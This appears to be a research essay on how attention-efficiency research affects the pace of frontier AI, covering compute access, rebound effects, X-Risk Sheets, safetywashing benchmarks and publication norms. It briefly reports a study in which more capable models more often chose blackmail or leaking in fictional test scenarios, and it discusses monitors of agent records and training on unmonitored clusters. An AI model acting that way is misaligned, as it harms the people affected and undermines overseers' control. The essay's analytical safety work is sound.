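Suppose a leading lab can use 10²⁶ FLOPs to train a model and a smaller rival can use 10²⁵, and both learn of a method that makes training ten times as efficient. The rival can now match the leader's previous best model, while the leader can build one that would previously have taken 10²⁷ FLOPs. The leader is as far ahead as before, but the rival can now build models with any dangerous abilities that only the leader's models had.

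If the gain grows with scale, the leader benefits more. If the method multiplies the leader's effective compute by 4 and the rival's by only 1.1, the leader's advantage grows from tenfold to about 36-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think developers with large budgets have in fact gained far more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

The share of compute that faster attention saves depends more on the length of the text than on the developer's budget. A leading lab that trains agents on very long tasks would save a larger share than a startup that trains on short ones. But faster attention may also let a small developer handle long contexts that a large one already can. Linear attention let MiniMax fit a million-token context on one machine, whereas a richer company could have bought more machines.

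DeepSeek-V3 is a well-known case of the access effect. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million processor-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better processors to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. This elevenfold difference comes from a mixture of experts, low-precision arithmetic and better data as well as from compressed attention. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

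Anthropic's disclosure has renewed concern about access. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models take so little compute, a developer might be able to train one on an unmonitored cluster. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered most Claude models and that the strongest had probably used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and that methods available later in 2026 cut the compute needed about threefold. A rival with those methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOPs to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how quickly a better method can lower the compute that regulators would have to watch for.

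An efficiency gain helps rivals reach a capability only if they learn the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A secret method improves only its owner's models, whereas a published attention paper lets other developers improve theirs and reach existing capabilities with less compute.

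### Where the savings go

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, that companies respond to efficiency gains by spending more on training because more intelligent systems are so valuable. He wrote that the savings go entirely into smarter models, and that the only limit is how much money a company has.

The labs' spending on compute has risen. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. The compute needed for a given capability was falling several-fold every year, so the labs could have cut their spending sharply if they had wanted only to maintain their 2023 capabilities.

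It is less clear that the money goes into training smarter models. Meta's processors each ran at about 400 trillion FLOPs per second when training Llama 3.1 405B, and MiniMax put the rental cost of a similar processor at about $2 per hour. At those rates, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Reinforcement learning uses processors less efficiently, so a real model could cost several times more. Even a $1 billion model would cost only a tenth of what Anthropic spent in one quarter.

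The rest must pay for serving customers, experiments, unreleased models and infrastructure for the future. Experiments fit Amodei's claim because they also help make models smarter, but serving customers fits it only indirectly, by bringing in revenue that can pay for research. So the claim that savings go *entirely* into smarter models is too strong for a company that now earns billions of dollars from serving customers.

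Revenue has grown even faster than spending. Rubio-Licht reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (2026) that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. The company lost $23.3 billion in the quarter and expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs. But revenue plus the loss implies total costs of about $40 billion, and You's estimate for compute is only a quarter of that, so other expenses probably contributed a lot to the loss.

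A rebound effect is growth in the use of a service because it has become cheaper. If the cost of a task halves and customers order three times as many tasks, total spending on compute rises by 50%. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. This fits a strong rebound, but efficiency was not the only cause. The models also became much better, and customers would have bought more even at the old prices.

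Prices show more directly who gains access. In the same essay, Amodei compared the original GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later. The newer model did better on almost every test and cost customers about a tenth as much. Anyone satisfied with GPT-4's abilities therefore benefits greatly. Many customers, however, move to the newest model, so their bills rise even though the price of any given ability falls. Prices are also a poor guide to a seller's costs when the seller is losing billions of dollars.

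How a lab uses its savings depends on what it is short of. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. Chips may be a tighter limit. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than spending at Anthropic or OpenAI. A lab that can't get enough chips has good reason to use every chip that a better method frees up.

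This weakens the distinction between methods that help with serving and methods that help with training. If a lab compresses its KV caches and can serve the same customers with 20% fewer processors, it could use the freed processors for research, even if the compression method is useless for training. It could also use them to serve more customers, and may well prefer to because revenue is growing so fast.

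Memory may matter as much as arithmetic in this choice. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well chips run models. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chips' ability to run agents is therefore improving faster than their arithmetic alone would suggest. Demand has still kept up, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in eight months.

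Research compute is where savings are most likely to advance the frontier. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵.

If a new attention method makes experiments 1.5 times as efficient, the lab can run 1.5 times as many on the same processors. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.5⁰·⁴⁵, or about 1.2. The formula also implies that a lab that divides its research budget well will always spend 45% of it on compute. When experiments get cheaper, the lab runs more of them instead of cutting the compute budget, much as Amodei described.

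AI itself may strengthen the incentive to save compute. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers also give the company a reason to buy more compute for experiments, and that AI's share falls below 50% once the extra compute is counted separately. On that view, the faster researchers and AI systems produce ideas, the more a lab gains from a method that lets it test them with less compute.

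## How to estimate the effect of one piece of research

The growth rates in the previous section describe whole companies or the whole field, but a researcher with one attention paper needs to know how much that paper adds. The researcher can describe the paper's side effects on frontier AI with an existing questionnaire, then use a few assumptions to estimate how many days sooner progress would happen because of the paper. For most attention papers that number is probably small, mainly because leading developers are unlikely to use the method.

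### Measuring safety and capability separately

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for a problem in safety research. Researchers can often raise a model's safety score by making the model more capable overall, but this also strengthens the abilities that make it dangerous when someone misuses it or loses control of it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effects on both safety and capability. One of their examples is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice inputs unlike those it has seen before. A researcher would measure how much a new method improves detection and how much it improves accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of detection. A method that adds two points of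 detection without changing accuracy improves the balance between safety and capability, but one that also adds four points of accuracy does not, because that much accuracy usually comes with two points of detection. They show that more accurate image models tend to detect anomalies better, but that researchers can also improve detection without simply raising accuracy.

Hendrycks applied the same test to whole research areas in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts. Training a model to be honest, or to state only what it believes, need not make it more knowledgeable, whereas training it to be truthful also rewards accuracy, which is a general capability. Even work on honesty carries some risk, because a lie detector might uncover hidden knowledge that developers could use to make the model more capable.

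### An X-Risk Sheet for a streaming-attention paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their analysis into the X-Risk Sheet, a list of 15 questions for authors to answer about their own paper. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Some questions ask for a written answer, and others have a checkbox. A ticked box is usually a reason to doubt that the work improves safety, though no single answer is decisive.

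The table fills in the sheet for a hypothetical paper modelled on the work of Kochetkova and colleagues. Its streaming algorithm needs half as much memory as earlier ones for the same error. The proof assumes that the query and key vectors are not too long, and the paper reports tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

| Question (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How should the work reduce existential risk? | The authors don't intend it to. |
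| 2. Which hazards does it reduce directly? | None. |
| 3. Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Perhaps the cost of monitoring AI agents that produce long records. |
| 4. In what scenario could it save many lives or be highly beneficial? | A monitor reads an agent's whole record and notices preparations for an attack. |
| 5. Are the results fragile? | Tick. The proof needs an assumption about the vectors, and the models are much smaller than the frontier's. |
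| 6. Is it implausible that a machine could ever far outperform people at the task? | No tick. Only machines do this task. |
| 7. Does the approach depend on human reliability or expert supervision? | No tick. |
| 8. Does it trade off against capability or economic value? | No tick. It saves money. |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capability? | It doesn't. |
| 10. How could it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | Developers could afford more and longer rollouts in reinforcement learning. |
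| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Tick. The authors test it on standard long-text benchmarks. |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, scalability or data compression? | Tick, for all three. |
| 13. Does general cognitive ability predict the skill in people? | No tick. People don't compress caches. |
| 14. Does it advance safety by way of capabilities? | Tick, if the authors count cheaper monitoring as a safety benefit. |
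| 15. What else is uncertain? | Whether developers will adopt it, and how soon someone else would have found it. |

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask Question 8 because companies under competitive pressure may refuse a safety method that makes their products worse. An empty box means the method doesn't have this drawback. That is a good sign for a safety paper, but for an attention paper it is a reason to expect that developers will use the method to build stronger models.

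Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in sheets for five existing papers, one of which includes an efficiency gain. To finish its experiments on whether game-playing agents behave morally, the Jiminy Cricket paper modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they leave the box for question 12 empty because other tools already offered similar speedups. Someone who developed another method for compressing the KV cache could give the same reason. The sheet has no question about how long others would have taken to achieve the same gain, so a reader can't use it to check such a claim.

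### When a paper has no safety goal

The sheet was a tool for safety papers, and using it for an attention paper with no entries on the safety side causes two problems.

The checklist can't distinguish large effects from small ones. If a paper doesn't improve safety, any capability gain worsens the balance between safety and capabilities. A method that saves 1% of a lab's compute gets the same tick for question 12 as one that saves half. The answers only confirm that the paper is capabilities research, which was already clear.

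The recommended measurement of capability can also miss the effect entirely. Streaming attention only approximates ordinary attention, so a model's score on a standard test should at best stay the same. By that measure the method has no capabilities externality, even if it lets a developer run ten times as many rollouts. To find the externality, a researcher would have to train one model with the new method and one without, spend the same number of processor-hours on each, and compare the results. Few people who write attention papers could afford to do this at close to a frontier lab's scale.

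### How closely safety scores follow capability

Authors might try to supply the missing safety goal by testing their method on a safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed why this can mislead. They use the word in the title for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and they measured how easily it could happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability.
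2. They found the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They compared the ranking of the models by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
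|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get around safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

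For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%. About half of the safety tests followed capability closely. QuALITY matters most here because researchers have used it in experiments on supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors, and it tests what long-context research aims to improve. An author who reported better QuALITY scores as a safety benefit would in effect be reporting a capability gain.

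Studies from 2026 suggest that safety is also hard to reduce to one score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single underlying "safety ability" explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three separate abilities explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a gain on one benchmark often came with a loss on another.

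*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge also ranked models similarly, even when they were supposed to measure different things.

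The choice of metric can determine the result even within one benchmark. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the benchmark's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, so a small sample can be misleading. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a usual score of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

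All these correlations compare finished models that differ in size, data and training, so they can't isolate the effect of one paper's new attention method on safety or capability.

### What authors write about impact

Many papers already include a short statement about their effects on society. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required one in 2020. It made the statement optional a year later and introduced a checklist (Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues, 2022). *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), a survey of all the statements from 2020, found that authors wrote more about positive effects than negative ones, and that the statements varied widely in length.

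NeurIPS guidance partly excuses attention researchers from estimating the effects of their work. NeurIPS (2022) told authors that they might mention deepfakes if their work improves the quality of generated images or text, but that they need not mention faster training of deepfake models if they develop a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks. A faster attention method is not exactly an optimisation algorithm, but it affects AI in the same indirect way, by making many other things faster. *Fast KVzip* (2026), a paper on cache eviction, still reproduces this exemption in its checklist. NeurIPS (2025) did not require a section on broader impacts.

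Some attention papers report little or nothing about their impacts. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) and *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) use a stock sentence saying that the work has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) identifies no impacts that need discussion. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist's question about impacts, explaining that it focuses on efficiency.

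The argument that efficiency is harmless in itself fails if a developer spends the savings on longer reasoning or more training. Some papers make versions of this argument. *AdaSplash* (2025) foresees no direct consequences from sparsity. *Double-P* (2026) expects none beyond those of language models in general, because its method adds no capabilities that change how people use them. *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (2026) also says its method adds no such capabilities, but acknowledges that lower costs could amplify both good and harmful uses.

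A few statements name particular harms:

- *Still* (2026), on compacting the caches of finished models, mentions harmful automation and surveillance over long records.
- *CASK* (2026) concedes that cheaper long reasoning could "modestly reduce the barrier" to producing manipulative content on a large scale.
- *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) raises jobs and privacy, but judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.
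- *ChunkKV* (2025) expects that more efficient models could lead to more use, with good and bad results.

The benefits they list are lower energy use and wider access. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) also lists these two, and leaves the wider effects to further research. These examples are not a representative sample, but they discuss only who might use existing models more, not whether a leading lab might use the savings to train a stronger one.

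### An illustrative estimate in days

The calculation below puts a rough size on that missing effect. Its inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts fit together.

Suppose attention takes 20% of the compute that matters for building frontier models, and a new method halves its cost. By the speedup formula used earlier, the lab's compute goes 1/(0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11 times as far. To turn this into time, compare it with how fast effective compute grows anyway. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, and better hardware and higher spending together add a factor of 4.1, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year. The time gained is then

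365 × ln(1.11)/ln(24.6) ≈ 12 days.

The method gives the lab the same gain as 12 days of ordinary progress. If attention takes 80% of the compute and a method lets it run on a tenth as much, total compute falls by a factor of 3.57, which is equivalent to about 145 days of ordinary progress.

| Attention's share of compute | Cost halved | Ten times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 days | 23 days | 25 days |
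| 80% | 58 days | 145 days | 183 days |

Even 12 days would be a lot for one paper. If seventeen papers each gave a 1.11x gain, the gains would multiply to about 6x, a whole year of algorithmic progress. Researchers publish far more efficiency papers than that every year, so the typical one must contribute much less.

One reason is that leading developers never use most methods. Another is that somebody else might soon have found the same one. A simple way to include both is

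expected effect = chance of adoption × the smaller of days gained and lead time.

If a frontier lab has a 10% chance of adopting the 145-day method, and another team would have published it 60 days later, the expected effect is 0.1 × 60, or 6 days.

The full 60 days is a high estimate of the effect. A model that the lab was about to finish might arrive up to 60 days sooner. But a milestone that was a year away without the method would arrive on the same date whether or not the first team published, unless the lab used its head start to speed up other research.

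### Which input matters most

The table starts from a middle case and changes one input at a time to compare their effects. In the middle case, attention uses 40% of the relevant compute, the method cuts attention's compute to a quarter, the lead time is 90 days, and the chance of adoption is 10%. The method is then worth about 41 days to a lab that adopts it, so the expected effect is 4.1 days.

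| Input | Range | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a frontier lab adopts the method | 1% to 50% | 0.4 to 20 days |
| Attention's share of the relevant compute | 10% to 80% | 0.9 to 9 days |
| Lead time | 1 week to 2 years | 0.7 to 4.1 days |
| Reduction in attention's cost | 2 to 10 times | 2.5 to 5.1 days |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 50-fold to 2-fold | 2.4 to 6.2 days |

The chance of adoption matters most because it varies so much from paper to paper. DeepSeek is almost certain to adopt an attention method that its own engineers design for its next model. A theorem about the memory of streaming algorithms might have less than a 1% chance of changing how any frontier lab trains its models. An author can improve their estimate of this chance by checking whether the method works with the hybrid models and compressed caches that developers now use, since a leading lab would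 gain little from a method that doesn't.

Once a lab decides to adopt a method, attention's share of its compute matters more than how much the method reduces attention's compute. In the 20% row of the earlier table, even eliminating attention's compute would gain only 25 days. Outsiders can only guess the share for the leading labs. Lead time affects the estimate only if it is shorter than the gain. In the middle case, the estimate is the same whether rivals would have needed two months or two years.

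The estimate leaves out ideas that a paper inspires. A theorem that no lab uses might still lead someone to a practical method, as the early papers on block selection led to DeepSeek's sparse attention. The estimate also assumes that progress always grows in proportion to compute. If a lab is waiting for slow experiments or is short of good training tasks, faster attention saves fewer days than the formula gives.

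### Whether acceleration is good or bad

The estimate in days measures how much the research speeds up AI, not whether that is good or bad. People who consider acceleration harmful usually do so because safety research needs time, and there is less time to prepare if powerful systems arrive sooner. Christiano gives a day of faster capabilities ten times the weight of a day of faster safety research. By that weighting, the 4.1 days of acceleration in the middle case would cancel out 41 days of progress on safety.

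Hendrycks and Mazeika are more neutral about capability itself, because a more intelligent model can avoid accidents more easily but can also do more harm if someone directs it badly. They expect that humanity will eventually need more capable AI to reach its full potential, but they still advise safety researchers to leave improving capabilities to others, since plenty of people are already doing it. Ren and colleagues argue that greater capability improves some safety properties, such as truthfulness, but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

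Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were better at telling safe from unsafe agent records. MMLU results had a correlation of 0.71 with a score that weights both kinds of record equally. But in fictional scenarios that gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44, with knowledge measured by MMLU and a science test together).

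Those who welcome acceleration point to what people could do with better and cheaper AI. The mentions of access and energy in the impact statements are a modest version of this argument. Someone who fears a sudden jump more than steady progress might also want developers to use an efficiency gain now, for the reasons Christiano gave about overhangs.

Long contexts also have uses in safety work. An agent can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task, and a monitor that reads all of them must compute attention over the same long text. Reducing that compute would let a developer check complete records instead of samples. *CASK* adds that smaller caches let researchers with modest hardware study how models behave in long contexts. It also warns that compression errors can silently change a model's reasoning. A developer who tests a model with a full cache and then releases it with a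 compressed one is releasing a slightly different system from the one tested.

Cheaper monitoring doesn't automatically improve the balance, because the agents become cheaper too. Suppose a company spends $10 on monitoring for every $100 it spends on running agents, and both costs fall by half. If it runs the same number of agents, it can check each record twice for the same money. If it runs twice as many, the same monitoring budget covers only one check per record, as before.

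The balance could improve if a method helped monitors more than agents. A monitor reads a long record and writes a short verdict, so most of its work is prefill, while most of the work for a model reasoning about mathematics is decoding. A method that speeds up only prefill would therefore help the monitor more. Streaming attention mainly saves memory during decoding, so it probably helps the model that writes the long text more than the one that checks it.

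## Rules proposed for publishing efficiency research

A researcher who has estimated an attention paper's effect must still decide whether to publish it, and in what form. Since 2018, several organisations have proposed rules for such decisions, ranging from a paragraph about consequences to an international treaty. Most wrote their rules for other work, such as research on AI safety or on systems that criminals could misuse, so applying them to faster attention takes some interpretation.

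| Rule | What happens to a new attention method |
|---|---|
| Impact statement | The authors publish it with a note on its possible effects |
| Review before release | The authors publish it unless a reviewer objects |
| Delayed or partial publication | It appears months later, or without its code |
| Sharing with trusted groups | Only people the authors trust see it |
| Non-disclosure by default | It stays inside the organisation unless someone makes a case for releasing it |
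| Legal limits | The authors may not develop or describe it |

### Statements and reviews

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) is a white paper with six recommendations, two each for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It recommends that researchers state in every paper what the work contributes and why they did it, what might follow from it, and how much computation it took. It recommends that leaders review possible consequences early in a project and commend staff who identify bad ones, and that conferences consider consequences in ordinary peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

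These recommendations cover fundamental advances in AI technology, so they apply to a faster attention method. The white paper also says that authors who contribute more have a greater duty to consider the effects, so a new mechanism calls for more thought than a slightly faster kernel. But the harms it lists are accidents, unintended consequences, inappropriate uses, malicious use and "other systemic harms". A researcher worried about the pace of AI would have to count acceleration under the last category.

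All six recommendations are voluntary. NeurIPS made its impact statements optional after a year, and attention researchers who write one rarely discuss stronger models. A risk review at a conference would also come too late for many attention papers, because authors usually post them online first. DeepSeek releases its designs in technical reports, which don't need a conference's approval.

An organisation can review its research before publishing it. Anthropic has said that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and that it has a formal procedure for difficult cases. Outsiders can't tell how often this review stops a paper from being published. A company that sells AI models also has a commercial reason to withhold efficiency methods, so outsiders can infer little about its concern for safety from its silence about attention.

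### Publishing later, or without the code

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, to watch for misuse before releasing the largest. An algorithm is harder to release in stages because a competent engineer who understands the idea can write the program, though authors can still leave out the parts that take the most work.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a 2026 example from computer security. Researchers built a prototype virus that uses a language model to plan its attacks. They published the overall design and the success rates, but left out several planning steps and didn't name the model.

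An attention researcher could similarly publish a theorem or a design but withhold the fast GPU code. Moonshot's MoBA shows how long this might delay other developers, who had to wait nine months for the fast code in FlashMoBA. AI systems now write this kind of code well, so withholding it would probably delay them less.

Delaying publication has a similar limit, because it stops working as soon as a rival publishes the same method. It also slows only the lab's rivals, since the lab itself can build the unpublished method into its next model. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait for "strategic" papers on generative AI to protect its competitive position.

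### H3 and Hyena

The best-known dispute about publishing research that led to more efficient attention began with work in interpretability, the study of how a trained model produces its output. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The team argued that these heads explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its context.

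Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to find out why state space models were worse at language than attention models, though they need much less computation on long texts. The paper tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to answer "2".

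The older state space models often failed, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do what the tasks required. It handles the pair "a 2" as follows:

1. One state space model keeps a short record of recent tokens, which shows that "a" came just before "2".
2. The layer multiplies this record by the current value, so that "2" passes into a longer-lasting memory only if the preceding token was "a".
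3. A second state space model holds "2" for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" appears again, another multiplication releases "2" into the output.

The researchers then trained models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. In the table, S4D and GSS are older state space designs. The first two rows give percent accuracy on the artificial tasks, and the last two give perplexity (lower is better).

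| Test | S4D | GSS | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Web text | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Web text, with two attention layers added | not reported | 19.8 | 19.6 | |

Without attention layers, H3 improved on GSS by 3.0 points and came close to attention. With two attention layers in each model, H3's lead over GSS shrank to 0.2 points, and both hybrids beat the ordinary transformer. Attention layers can do the recall that H3 was designed for, so the idea from interpretability added little to models that had them. Developers of large models have nearly always kept some attention layers, which suggests that the Anthropic work on induction heads helped them less than H3's results without attention imply. However, the test covers only one small model size.

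Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) went further in *Hyena Hierarchy* and removed attention altogether. They chose their design using recall tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the study of a network's internal mechanisms. With 335 million parameters, their model, Hyena, predicted text as well as a transformer and used 20% less computation. At 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran 100 times as fast as FlashAttention. That figure covers only the operation that replaces attention, so a whole model would gain far less.

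*The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, a later article by Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, traced the origins of one important component of Hyena, which mixes each token with its neighbours before the main operation. Anthropic's researchers had proposed something similar in their work on induction heads, but so had the team behind RWKV, another alternative to attention, so Hyena's designers might have found the idea without Anthropic's paper.

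### The dispute over interpretability papers

H3 worried some AI safety researchers because it seemed to confirm that understanding models better also helps people build stronger ones. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about the two papers, this concern was one reason for another post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. That post collected several researchers' views and proposed that authors publish work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and first show it to a few trusted people and organisations if it could advance them greatly.

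One commenter thought Anthropic's work on transformers was excellent but probably harmful to publish, and gave Hyena as an example of what it inspired. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, disagreed. Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve a model's capabilities. Nanda called trying to foresee every indirect effect "too hard and paralysing" and thought newcomers in particular worried far too much about it.

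The person who commented on H3's influence also claimed that no advance inspired by interpretability had reached the best models of the time. Hybrids have since become common among large open models, and H3 with two attention layers was an early hybrid. But the results for GSS show that other state space layers also worked well in a hybrid, so interpretability doesn't deserve much of the credit for the trend.

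The dispute is of limited help to someone with an ordinary attention paper, because both sides assumed that interpretability makes AI safer and disagreed about whether that benefit outweighs the side effects. A paper whose only purpose is to make attention faster has almost no safety benefit, so the post's rule would restrict it whenever the expected gain in capability was large. Stephen Casper, another researcher the post consulted, added that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all.

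### Sharing only with trusted groups

In the same post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, described an ideal version of restricted sharing. Interpretability researchers would share results freely with each other, keep them from everyone else, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

There is little sign that anyone has built such a community. A commenter asked how it would work across organisations and whether anyone had tried it. The proposer replied that it mostly meant keeping results within a single research group, for lack of better ideas. Other suggestions included a private preprint site where authors would choose their readers, and agreements in which readers promise not to use what they learn to improve AI.

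The people best able to test a new attention mechanism are often the ones a cautious author would want to exclude. Testing it in a large model takes thousands of processors, and almost everyone with that many develops frontier models or hopes to. An interpretability researcher, by contrast, can get useful comments from a colleague who has no plans to build a stronger model.

Secrets also become harder to keep as groups grow. Conjecture calculates in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) that if each person keeps all the secrets with probability p, a group of 30 keeps them with probability p³⁰.

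| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

The calculation treats each person's behaviour as independent. It explains why Conjecture limits access even among its own staff.

### Secrecy by default

MIRI went further than selective sharing in 2018. Its *2018 update* (2018) says MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall.

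MIRI's main reason was that nobody could tell in advance where its ideas would lead. It thought its work on alignment might turn out to be like either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds to show how large the error in a calculation can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread a result like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that can.

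MIRI also had practical reasons for the policy. Its researchers had noticed that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of each idea before mentioning it. Explaining half-finished theories took time, and few outsiders had any use for them. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

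Faster attention fits neither of MIRI's comparisons, because it is clearly intended to make AI computations cheaper. Under MIRI's policy, it would stay internal unless someone showed a particular benefit for safety, such as cheaper monitoring. But keeping it secret would deprive the public of more than it did with MIRI's theories, which engineers had no use for. TurboQuant was in a popular serving program within three weeks of Google's announcement.

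Conjecture's policy addresses efficiency directly. It presumes that a new technique that "trains networks faster" is hazardous, along with any theory that leads to one. The same goes for telling outsiders that the company uses, or is interested in, such a technique from someone else's published paper, because this could draw attention to it. The policy has three levels:

- Only named individuals may know about a secret project.
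- Staff may discuss a private project with particular groups, such as another safety organisation.
- Anyone may know about a public project.

A method that speeds up only the use of a finished model isn't on the list of presumed hazards. It would still start as secret, the default for any technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities. All members of a private project and a strong majority of outside advisers must agree before the project can be published. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior manager, loses their job.

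Both policies bind only the organisations that adopted them and the people who work with them, and neither organisation was a major source of attention research. The policies matter mainly as models that groups researching attention could copy. No prominent group working on efficient attention has announced a similar policy for safety reasons.

### A treaty against algorithmic progress

MIRI later turned towards policy and outreach. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change because alignment research seemed unlikely to keep up with AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's most detailed proposal, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would make secrecy a legal requirement, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs, and require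 approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

More efficient algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. A run at the lower limit would then match today's banned runs after

ln(10²⁴/10²²)/ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

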